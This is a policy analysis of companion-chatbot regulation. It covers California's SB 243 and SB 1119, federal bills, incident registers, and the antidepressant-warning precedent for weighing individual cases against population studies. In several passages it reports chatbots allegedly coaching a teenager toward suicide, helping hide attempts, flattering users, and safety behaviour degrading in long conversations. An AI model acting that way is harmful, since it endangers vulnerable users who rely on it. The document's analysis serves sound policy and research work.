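The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars a company from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot isn't one. The company must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to keep sexual images from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

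The ban on encouraging suicide and the duty to refer people to a crisis line follow naturally from the cases, and they would be sensible even if chatbots had no average effect on suicide. The case for the reminders is weaker. According to figures OpenAI released in October 2026, fewer than 2 percent of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, so few would ever see a reminder. Those few may be the ones most at risk, but Setzer's case doesn't show that a reminder would have helped him.

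From July 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The July 2025 draft would have collected more useful data than the final law does.

| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Number of times the company detected suicidal thoughts | Number of crisis referrals it issued |
| Chatbot | Number of times the chatbot raised suicide with a user | A description of the protocol for preventing this |
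| Outside checks | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |

When Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that autumn, he wrote that SB 243's reports would help policymakers understand "the potential impact of companion chatbot interactions on mental health" (his message appears in a later analysis for the California Legislature). The reports can't do that, because the number of referrals can rise for several reasons. Suppose a company issues 100,000 referrals one year and 150,000 the next. Its users might be more distressed, but it might also have gained users, lowered its threshold for a referral, or referred the same people more often. Dividing by the number of users would at least account for growth, but the law limits the report to listed items, which don't include the number of users.

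The draft's count of how often a chatbot brought up suicide would have been the biggest improvement, because it measured the product's behaviour and not only users' distress. It could have shown whether the conduct alleged in the lawsuits was becoming rarer, though not whether chatbots cause suicides.

### Adam's Law

A year later California passed a second law, SB 1119, and named it after Adam Raine. Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* states as fact that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", although no jury has decided his parents' case. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

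This time the legislature had better population evidence available, but the staff briefing didn't always use it well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) listed four suicides and four cases of actual or suggested violence against others. It also summarised a newspaper report that "preliminary statistics are trending in a troubling direction". The report gave OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but a single estimate can't show a trend.

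The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers much more than crisis referrals. From July 2027, the default limits for children will be one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from flattering children excessively, simulating romantic interest in them or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a helpline.

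The rules on conversational style have some experimental support. In trials, warmer chatbots made adults more attached, and flattering ones left them slightly less satisfied with other people. Nobody has run a comparable trial of a one-hour limit. None of these trials included children, so lawmakers had to extrapolate for both the style rules and the time limit.

Adam's Law will probably improve case-level evidence more than population-level evidence. Companies must keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, so fewer families will find the log missing. The July 2026 draft would also have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on audits and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. But neither provision appears in the official summary of the final law, reproduced in CalMatters (2026). The attorney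 general can request an audit report only for cause, and must keep it confidential.

### Bills in Congress

The same families have influenced the federal debate. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The next month, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

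Other senators prefer to regulate chatbots for children without banning them. In June 2026 John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, for imposing a single approach on parents (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

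The House and Senate disagree about how strict to be. In June the House passed a package on children's online safety by a large majority (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee approved four bills of its own, some of them about chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). One of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, mainly concerns social media and passed the committee unanimously (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

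None of these bills had become law by mid-November. At that time, senators hoped to attach some online safety measures to the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one measure, which would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms but doesn't specifically address chatbots. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one.

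State legislatures have been much busier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

### Rokia and the millions

The usual explanation for the power of individual cases is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to one named person than to many anonymous ones. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill in an unrelated questionnaire, then let them donate some of the money to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. A second read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans, and a third read both.

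| What people read | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Rokia's story | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.14 |
| Both | $1.43 |

Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations. In another experiment, teaching people that identified victims attract more donations than anonymous ones made them give less to Rokia but no more to the anonymous victims. If lawmakers reacted the same way, warning them about the influence of individual stories might make them care less about Adam Raine without making them care more about harm spread across many people.

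Later research has found a much weaker effect. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, so the original result might still hold for real money. But it no longer seems safe to treat the effect as a strong and general feature of human psychology.

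The experiments are also only loosely comparable to a legislative hearing. Rokia and the anonymous children both needed food. A legislator who hears from Megan Garcia and then reads about a small average change in loneliness is comparing a death with a mild feeling. Garcia's account also includes an accusation against a company, which the loneliness figure does not. Most people would react more strongly to the death even if names made no difference. Lawmakers in 2025 also could not have ignored a convincing population estimate of chatbots' effect on suicide, because there wasn't one.

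People also handle statistics less carefully than stories. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, lists eleven suicides that people have attributed to chatbots and describes those of Setzer and Raine in detail. It also states that about 1,500 suicidal people may be using ChatGPT each week. That is close to the number of users who would be expected to die by suicide in a week even if ChatGPT had no effect. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users express suicidal plans or intent, 800 times as many. The report also cites the trial by Fang and colleagues as evidence that relying on chatbots can worsen loneliness, although participants chose how long they used the chatbot.

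### In defence of starting with cases

Individual cases can show how a product fails long before there is enough data to measure how often it fails. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* after noticing severe abnormalities in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. If everyone had waited for a large controlled study, more children would have been injured.

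Chatbots provide a smaller example. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". That fault could show up in a log covering months of conversation, but never in a survey of depression scores. Engineers who know about the fault can test for it and try to fix it, whatever the relative risk turns out to be.

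A case can also show that a company failed in a duty. If a chatbot helps a child hide a suicide attempt, lawmakers can prohibit that conduct without knowing how often it happens. The rule places almost no burden on users, and nobody has a legitimate interest in the conduct it forbids.

This defence doesn't extend to every rule that lawmakers have based on cases. Thalidomide's effects stood out because such limb defects are extremely rare, whereas depression and suicidal thoughts are common among teenagers whether or not they use chatbots. Banning companion chatbots for all minors, or limiting their hours of use, also restricts millions of children who were never in danger, some of whom may benefit from the product. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how many children the product harms and how many it helps, and a collection of cases can't show either number.

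### What counts as an incident

Governments and researchers also collect cases in incident registers, which are a little like the databases of air accidents and drug reactions. An entry usually needs an event, a date and an AI system that led to the harm. Someone has to notice the event and report it, or a journalist has to write about it.

The definitions differ in how much harm they require and how closely the AI system must be connected to it.

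| | Harm required | Link to the AI system | Would one user's suicide count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, among others | The system "directly or indirectly leads to" it | Yes, if the link is reasonably likely |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Mainly death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk | Varies with the type of incident | Almost certainly not |
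| OECD monitor, "AI incident" | Harm to the health of a person or group, among others | The system "directly or indirectly leads to" it | Yes, if the link is accepted |

The European definition covers more cases than companies must report. The duty to report applies to providers of systems the law classes as high-risk, which most companion chatbots are not, and to makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. A striking chat log might meet that test for a particular user, but a relative risk of 1.2 from a population study would not.

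SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a chatbot contributed to 720 suicides over a year, each in a different home, the deaths would far exceed 50 but wouldn't be a single incident.

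Only the OECD's definition leaves much room for diffuse harm, because it includes a "series of events" and harm to groups. But the OECD's monitor draws on news reports, and if ordinary use of AI is making many people slightly lonelier, journalists have no specific event or identifiable victim to report on.

Incident registers don't record benefits. They leave out, for example, Replika users' reports that the chatbot had prevented suicide attempts. A rise in entries may also only reflect wider use or more press attention.

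### A records study becomes an incident

In February 2026 the OECD's monitor logged the Danish study of psychiatric notes as an AI incident. The reason given in the entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, is that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Software wrote the summary and the reasoning, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report them as the official views of the OECD or its members.

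The Danish study can't support that wording, because it had no comparison group and its researchers say it isn't evidence of a causal effect. Even if chatbots harmed all 38 of the patients it identified, "directly" would be too strong for a patient whose chatbot use reduced his sleep and so worsened his mania. The OECD's definition doesn't require a direct link, so the entry didn't need the word "directly".

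The entry makes a separate mistake in mentioning suicides, since the study's relevant category was suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The deaths probably came from lawsuits that the news articles also discussed, because the entry refers to legal action. Combining the deaths with the study makes it look as if a study of 54,000 patients had found that chatbots cause suicide, when very few of those patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot.

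A more accurate summary would be that psychiatric notes describe 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. The monitor also has a category for hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, and one for complementary information. Either would have fit the study as a whole better, although a few of the patients' cases might qualify as incidents if their notes were detailed enough.

The entry also shows why counting incidents is risky. It records 38 patients, whose notes cover almost three years, as one incident that became visible through newspaper reports, while a single death can have its own entry. The AI Incident Database, a separate register run by a non-profit, has the same counting problem, but its definition of an incident is more cautious about cause, since it requires only an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated.

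## How regulators could weigh cases against population studies

Drug regulators have often faced alarming individual cases before anyone had good population data. The closest precedent for chatbots is the dispute over whether antidepressants make some young people suicidal. Like the dispute over chatbots, it began with a few striking cases in which the patients' illness could explain the outcome, and it concerned a product that seemed to help many of its users.

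### From six patients to a boxed warning

In 1990 the psychiatrist Martin Teicher and two colleagues described six adults with depression who they believed had become suicidal because of Prozac. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a public meeting about the drug the next year. Laughren's *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)* (2006) describes how families spoke there about relatives whose suicides they blamed on Prozac. The FDA had received many reports of suicidality (suicidal thoughts or behaviour) in people taking the drug, but its staff showed that the reports had followed the publicity. Prozac's manufacturer had pooled its trials and found no increase in suicidality. Most of the advisory committee saw no clear evidence of a risk in adults and recommended no change to the label.

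The evidence changed in May 2003, when GlaxoSmithKline gave the FDA an analysis of its trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, in children. Suicidal behaviour was more common among children who took the drug than among those given a placebo. The FDA asked the makers of eight other drugs to search their own trials. It later widened the search, because its staff worried that the companies had missed some events, and obtained data on individual patients.

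These trials were not designed to measure suicidality, and the companies had classified events inconsistently. Ten experts assembled by Columbia University therefore reviewed the event descriptions without knowing who had taken the drug. They also reviewed accidental injuries and overdoses, in case some had been suicide attempts.

The FDA presented the results in September 2004. In 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients, about 4 percent of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2 percent on placebo. Nobody died by suicide. On these figures, one more child became suicidal for every 50 who took the drug:

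1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.02) = 50

*Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* cites another analysis that found rates of 3 percent against 2 percent, or one extra case in every 100. It also raises the question of how many children would have to benefit to justify harming one more. Trials can measure how many children benefit and how many are harmed, but weighing one against the other is a value judgement.

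In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for antidepressants. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs to children, but were instructed to balance the risk against the clinical need and watch patients closely, according to *Text of Black-Box Warning* in Psychiatric News.

Each kind of evidence had a different role in that decision.

| Evidence | What the FDA did with it |
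|---|---|
| Six case reports | Reviewed its database and held a public meeting |
| Reports from doctors and the public | Looked for a pattern, but made allowance for publicity |
| One company's analysis of its trials | Demanded data from other companies |
| 24 pooled trials | Ordered a boxed warning |
| National trends in prescribing and suicide | Treated them as background |

*Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives a pooled relative risk of 1.95 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.98). That implies an excess fraction of 49 percent, so a court that required a doubling of the risk would have rejected every patient's claim. The FDA was still right to warn doctors, because a warning requires evidence of general causation, not proof that the drug harmed a particular child.

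The absence of suicides is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the trials excluded actively suicidal patients and participants saw clinicians very regularly (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*).

The FDA later reviewed trials in adults and found a similar problem among the youngest adults. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports five extra cases of suicidality per 1,000 people aged 18 to 24, twice the rate on placebo. The risk seemed to decline with age, and Laughren thought the drugs might even protect elderly patients. An average across adults of all ages, like the one the committee considered in 1991, could easily have hidden a risk to young adults.

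### Side effects of a warning

The warning may have done harm too. *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 11 studies that met its standards for reducing bias. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely, but the one study that measured monitoring found no increase. Several studies found that young people received less mental health care. Primary care doctors diagnosed 44 percent fewer cases of childhood depression, according to The Hospitalist. Suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs then rose markedly.

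Spielmans and colleagues had already criticised several studies that blamed the FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants for suicides. One study attributed a rise in youth suicide between 2003 and 2004 to the warning, which came out only in October 2004. The FDA had issued public advisories since 2003, however, which weakens the objection about timing. A study that used drug poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts is open to a better objection, because antidepressant use had changed by less than one percentage point. Critics attacked that study in seven letters, according to the BMJ, and some doubted that poisonings were a valid measure of attempts.

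The argument continued in 2026 in an exchange published by the Cato Institute. Critics of the warning wrote that it appeared to have increased youth suicide. Its defenders replied that prescribing had returned to its earlier level by 2010–2012, and that suicide had also risen steeply among Americans in their late fifties and early sixties, whom the warning did not cover. The critics answered that young Europeans had taken more antidepressants during the pandemic while youth suicide mostly held steady or fell.

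The evidence that the warning reduced treatment is fairly good, but the evidence that it caused deaths is weaker, because researchers had to estimate what would have happened without a warning that reached the whole country at once. Other researchers have used national trends from the years before the warning to suggest that the drugs prevent suicides, and one group estimated that Prozac had saved 33,600 lives. Laughren answered that such figures could not establish cause. The same caution should apply to trends that suggest the warning did harm.

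Regulators sometimes withdraw a warning. *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA asked the makers of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts after it found no increased risk.

### How drug safety monitoring works

Regulators routinely look for side effects, starting with spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients or companies describe a suspected reaction. Such a report requires only a suspicion, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

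Analysts then test for disproportionate reporting. They can't calculate how often a drug causes a reaction, because the database doesn't show how many people took the drug without trouble. They can compare the drug's reports with those for other drugs. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention suicidality, against 1,000 of 100,000 reports about all others. The proportional reporting ratio is:

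(40 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 4

One common rule treats a ratio of at least 2, based on three or more cases, as a safety signal if chance is unlikely to explain it. But a ratio of 4 doesn't mean the drug quadruples the risk. If newspaper coverage prompted 40 more people to report suicidality, the ratio would rise to 7.7 even though the drug was no more dangerous. This is a realistic concern, since reports linking antidepressants to suicidality increased in the United States and Britain before the official warnings, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*.

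The choice of comparison matters too. Even if antidepressants were harmless, they would generate more reports of suicidality than antibiotics, because depressed people take them. *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium* avoids much of this problem by comparing drugs that people take for similar illnesses.

A signal justifies a follow-up study, which needs a proper comparison group. The FDA was lucky in 2003 because companies had already run placebo-controlled trials to get their drugs approved. Without such trials, researchers have to use medical records, which can be misleading. In one study that Laughren describes, elderly patients who took newer antidepressants had almost five times the suicide risk of those who took other antidepressants, but only in the first month. Doctors may have given the newer drugs to the patients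 they were most worried about.

Finally, the regulator decides whether to do nothing, change the label, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it. Regulators with the same evidence can choose differently. In May 2003, British regulators advised against giving paroxetine to anyone under 18, whereas the FDA eventually chose a warning for all antidepressants.

### What would have to change for chatbots

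Unlike a drug, which stays the same for decades, a chatbot can change in a week. Suppose one month's version of a chatbot doubles the share of reports that mention delusions, from 1 to 2 percent. If reports include only the product's name, the share for the whole year will be about 1.08 percent, and analysts will probably miss the problem. Every report therefore needs a date and a model version. Users rarely know the version, but the company could attach it automatically.

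Follow-up studies would also have to be faster. The FDA's own results came 16 months after GlaxoSmithKline's analysis, and a chatbot company might replace its main model several times in that period. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that many models share, such as warmth or flattery, or by building a comparison into each release.

The biggest difference is who holds the data. The FDA could require drug companies to search their files, and then ask for more when it doubted the answers. Chatbot companies hold the conversations, user counts and update dates, and most outsiders can see none of these. *Social Platforms Data Access* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026) recommends a legal right for researchers to request data from social media companies, and a secure repository where accredited researchers can study it. Regulators could extend both ideas to chatbots.

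Conversations alone would not be enough. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. They propose that clinicians report suspected cases, patients donate their transcripts, and researchers link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. This would make individual cases far more informative. To calculate a risk, researchers would still need the same information about users who stayed well.

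Reports from the public could help find harms that clinicians never see. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how people feel unheard when experts tell them there is no evidence for something they have experienced. A register covering several companies' chatbots would let analysts compare products, as they do with drugs. But as with other incident registers, publicity would affect what people report.

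### How much evidence to require

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) makes the best-known argument for acting before the science is settled. It starts from the inquest into Molly Russell's death, where a coroner could reach a conclusion about one girl while scientists were still debating whether such technology harms people at all.

Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies do little safety research, leave it to independent scientists, and withhold the data those scientists need. Good causal evidence then arrives too late, regulators do nothing, and companies have even less reason to fund research. To break the cycle, they propose "minimum viable evidence", according to the University of Cambridge. A panel of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy, and researchers would test remedies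 while still studying the harm. The panel would require less evidence if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests.

Secrecy isn't evidence of harm, and under this last rule a regulator would intervene most quickly where it knew least. It might also choose a remedy that made things worse. The proposal is easier to defend if officials follow it as written, because it makes it easier to test remedies, but not to impose them permanently on everyone. Politicians may not maintain that distinction.

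A more cautious view is that regulators should have good causal evidence before they restrict a product that may also help people. Many depressed teenagers get no treatment, and some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) come closest to this position in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, where they argue that researchers should fix the recurring faults in studies of young people and technology before those faults spread to research on AI. That advice is compatible with early regulation, but it is a good reason not to treat many weak studies as strong evidence.

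Regulators may never get conclusive evidence. Detecting even a large increase in suicide would take an enormous study, with data that only companies can provide. If regulators wait for that evidence, a company could avoid regulation indefinitely by refusing to cooperate. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* also stresses that trials usually miss what would happen if everyone quit social media at the same time. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, object to reviews that prioritize small or null trial results over worrying observational studies.

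A third approach is to require stronger proof for measures that are more burdensome or harder to undo. Suppose that over ten years a restriction would prevent 100 serious harms a year if chatbots are dangerous. If they are not, it would deprive people of help, doing as much damage as 300 such harms a year. The table shows how confident a regulator should be that the danger is real before acting.

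| Situation | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| The regulator can repeal the restriction, and will learn the truth in a year whether or not it acts | 75% |
| The restriction will last ten years, and the regulator will learn the truth in a year whether or not it acts | 97% |
| The regulator can repeal the restriction, but will learn the truth only by trying it for a year | 23% |

In the first row, acting now instead of waiting gains 100 if the danger is real and loses 300 if it isn't, so the regulator should act only if the danger is at least three times as likely to be real as not. In the second, the loss from a mistake is 3,000. In the third, a year's trial risks 300 but could lead to a gain of 1,000 over the decade. This case is the best argument for Orben and Matias's idea of testing remedies early. It also shows that being able to repeal a law isn't enough, because somebody has to collect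 the evidence that would justify repealing it.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows in advance how much harm a measure will do. Adding a few sentences to a drug label seemed low-risk and easy to reverse, but it may have left depressed children without treatment, and the two sides were still arguing about it more than 20 years later.

### The prevention paradox

The size of each risk also affects which remedy makes sense. In the 1980s the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a small risk to many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few. One consequence, which he called the prevention paradox, is that a measure can do a lot of good for a population while offering little to each person in it.

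| | Ordinary users | Vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 500 million | 2 million |
| Added risk from the chatbot | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| People harmed | 500,000 | 100,000 |

A regulator who looked only at the totals would try to make the chatbot slightly safer for everyone, for example by making it less flattering. Reducing the added risk to ordinary users by a tenth would spare 50,000 people, as many as halving it for vulnerable users. A regulator who looked at individual risk would concentrate on vulnerable users, perhaps with crisis referrals or advice from their doctors, because preventing one case would require protecting only 20 of them, compared with 1,000 ordinary users.

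Individual cases would mostly reveal the smaller problem, the harm to vulnerable users. Suppose that 5 percent of both vulnerable and ordinary users would have suffered the outcome anyway. The relative risk would be 2 for vulnerable users but only 1.02 for ordinary users, so the excess fractions would be 50 percent and about 2 percent. Doctors and courts might recognise some of the 100,000 vulnerable users who were harmed, but could hardly ever identify one of the 500,000 ordinary users who were.

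A measure that covers everyone has to be extremely safe, so regulators shouldn't always prefer it. If it had a side effect that harmed one ordinary user in 1,000, perhaps by removing a source of comfort, it would do as much harm as it could prevent. At the same rate, a side effect among vulnerable users would harm 2,000 people, far fewer than the 100,000.

A measure aimed at vulnerable users has to identify them accurately. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary users, it would flag five million people, more than twice the number of vulnerable users. That error rate is tolerable if flagged users see a link to a crisis line, but not if the company locks their accounts.

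The severity of the harm also matters. If the 500,000 became a little lonelier and the 100,000 became psychotic, most people would address the psychosis first. The 1 in 1,000 figure is hypothetical. No study has found such a risk of serious illness among ordinary users, though none could have ruled it out.

### Matching measures to evidence

The different kinds of evidence are often strong enough for some measures and too weak for others.

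| Evidence | What it can justify | What it can't justify alone |
|---|---|---|
| Logs or tests showing dangerous replies | Fixing the fault and testing the repair | Limits on everyone's use |
| A safety signal | An investigation and access to company data | Claims about how many people the product harms |
| A higher risk in an identifiable group | Extra protection for that group | The same protection for everyone |
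| A reliable average effect | Broad limits if the harm is large enough, or none if it is negligible | A conclusion about one person's case |

The first row does not require an estimate of relative risk. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Morrin and colleagues describe a test the company published that October, which used 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version was more stable. A regulator could require such repairs and tests without knowing how many people the fault had harmed.

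A fix can also have side effects. Morrin and colleagues warn that a chatbot that abruptly stops talking when someone mentions suicide may not be safe, since people who call crisis lines often improve during the call. Companies should therefore test both whether a chatbot ends a dangerous conversation and how it does so.

Two official reports from 2026 interpret the evidence similarly but reach different conclusions about policy. In the International AI Safety Report, published in February, Bengio and colleagues found "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". They also thought that chatbots might amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable, and that such people tend to use AI more. Zhao and colleagues have since found that giving up AI made people slightly less lonely, but the report's conclusion still seems right for population evidence on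 depression, psychosis and suicide.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they explain that the market may not solve the problem because companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They also convert OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania into about 490,000 people a week. Unlike the hypothetical 500,000 in the example above, this number includes people who would have been ill anyway. It supports crisis referrals more than it supports limits on ordinary users.

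JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, also found little population-level evidence that chatbots' design causes harm (*AI Chatbots*, 2026). It recommended legislation anyway, because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies had not shown that they would make their products safe voluntarily. Amy Orben and others had advised the British government that documented harm to individuals has often been enough to change the rules for unsafe products, and JCOTS drew on that advice. This is a good argument for correcting a specific fault in a product, but a weaker one for restricting everyone's use of it.

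Most of JCOTS's proposals pass this test. It wants every chatbot to have a crisis protocol and an easy way to report harmful conversations. It cites logs from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm only 56.4 percent of the time. The logs show a fault worth fixing, but not how often chatbots fail, because these users are not typical. In a study with simulated teenagers, which avoids that selection problem, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to a crisis more than 80 percent of the time, and companion chatbots only 22.2 percent of the time.

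JCOTS also proposes that companies file risk assessments and report harmful incidents and crisis referrals to state agencies. A safety signal is enough to justify these requirements. But, as in California, referral counts will mean little without the number of users. The proposals also don't give independent researchers a right to study companies' data.

The JCOTS report's broader proposals have less support. Reminders to take a break every two hours would barely inconvenience users, but nobody has shown that they help. The report also proposes that chatbots, by default, flatter people less and avoid imitating empathy or using personal pronouns. Trials suggest that less warmth would reduce attachment, but they found no average benefit to emotional health. These defaults are still reasonable because adults could change them. One of the bills that prompted the report would have banned many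 companion chatbots for minors, whereas JCOTS prefers strict settings that parents can loosen. Strict settings seem the better choice, given how little anyone knows about the average effect on children.

JCOTS suggests reviewing the new data after a year to judge the quality of companies' reports and what lawmakers could learn from them, but the proposed review would not assess whether users were better off. Virginia could learn more by having companies introduce the new defaults for randomly chosen adults a few months before everyone else and comparing how the two groups fared.
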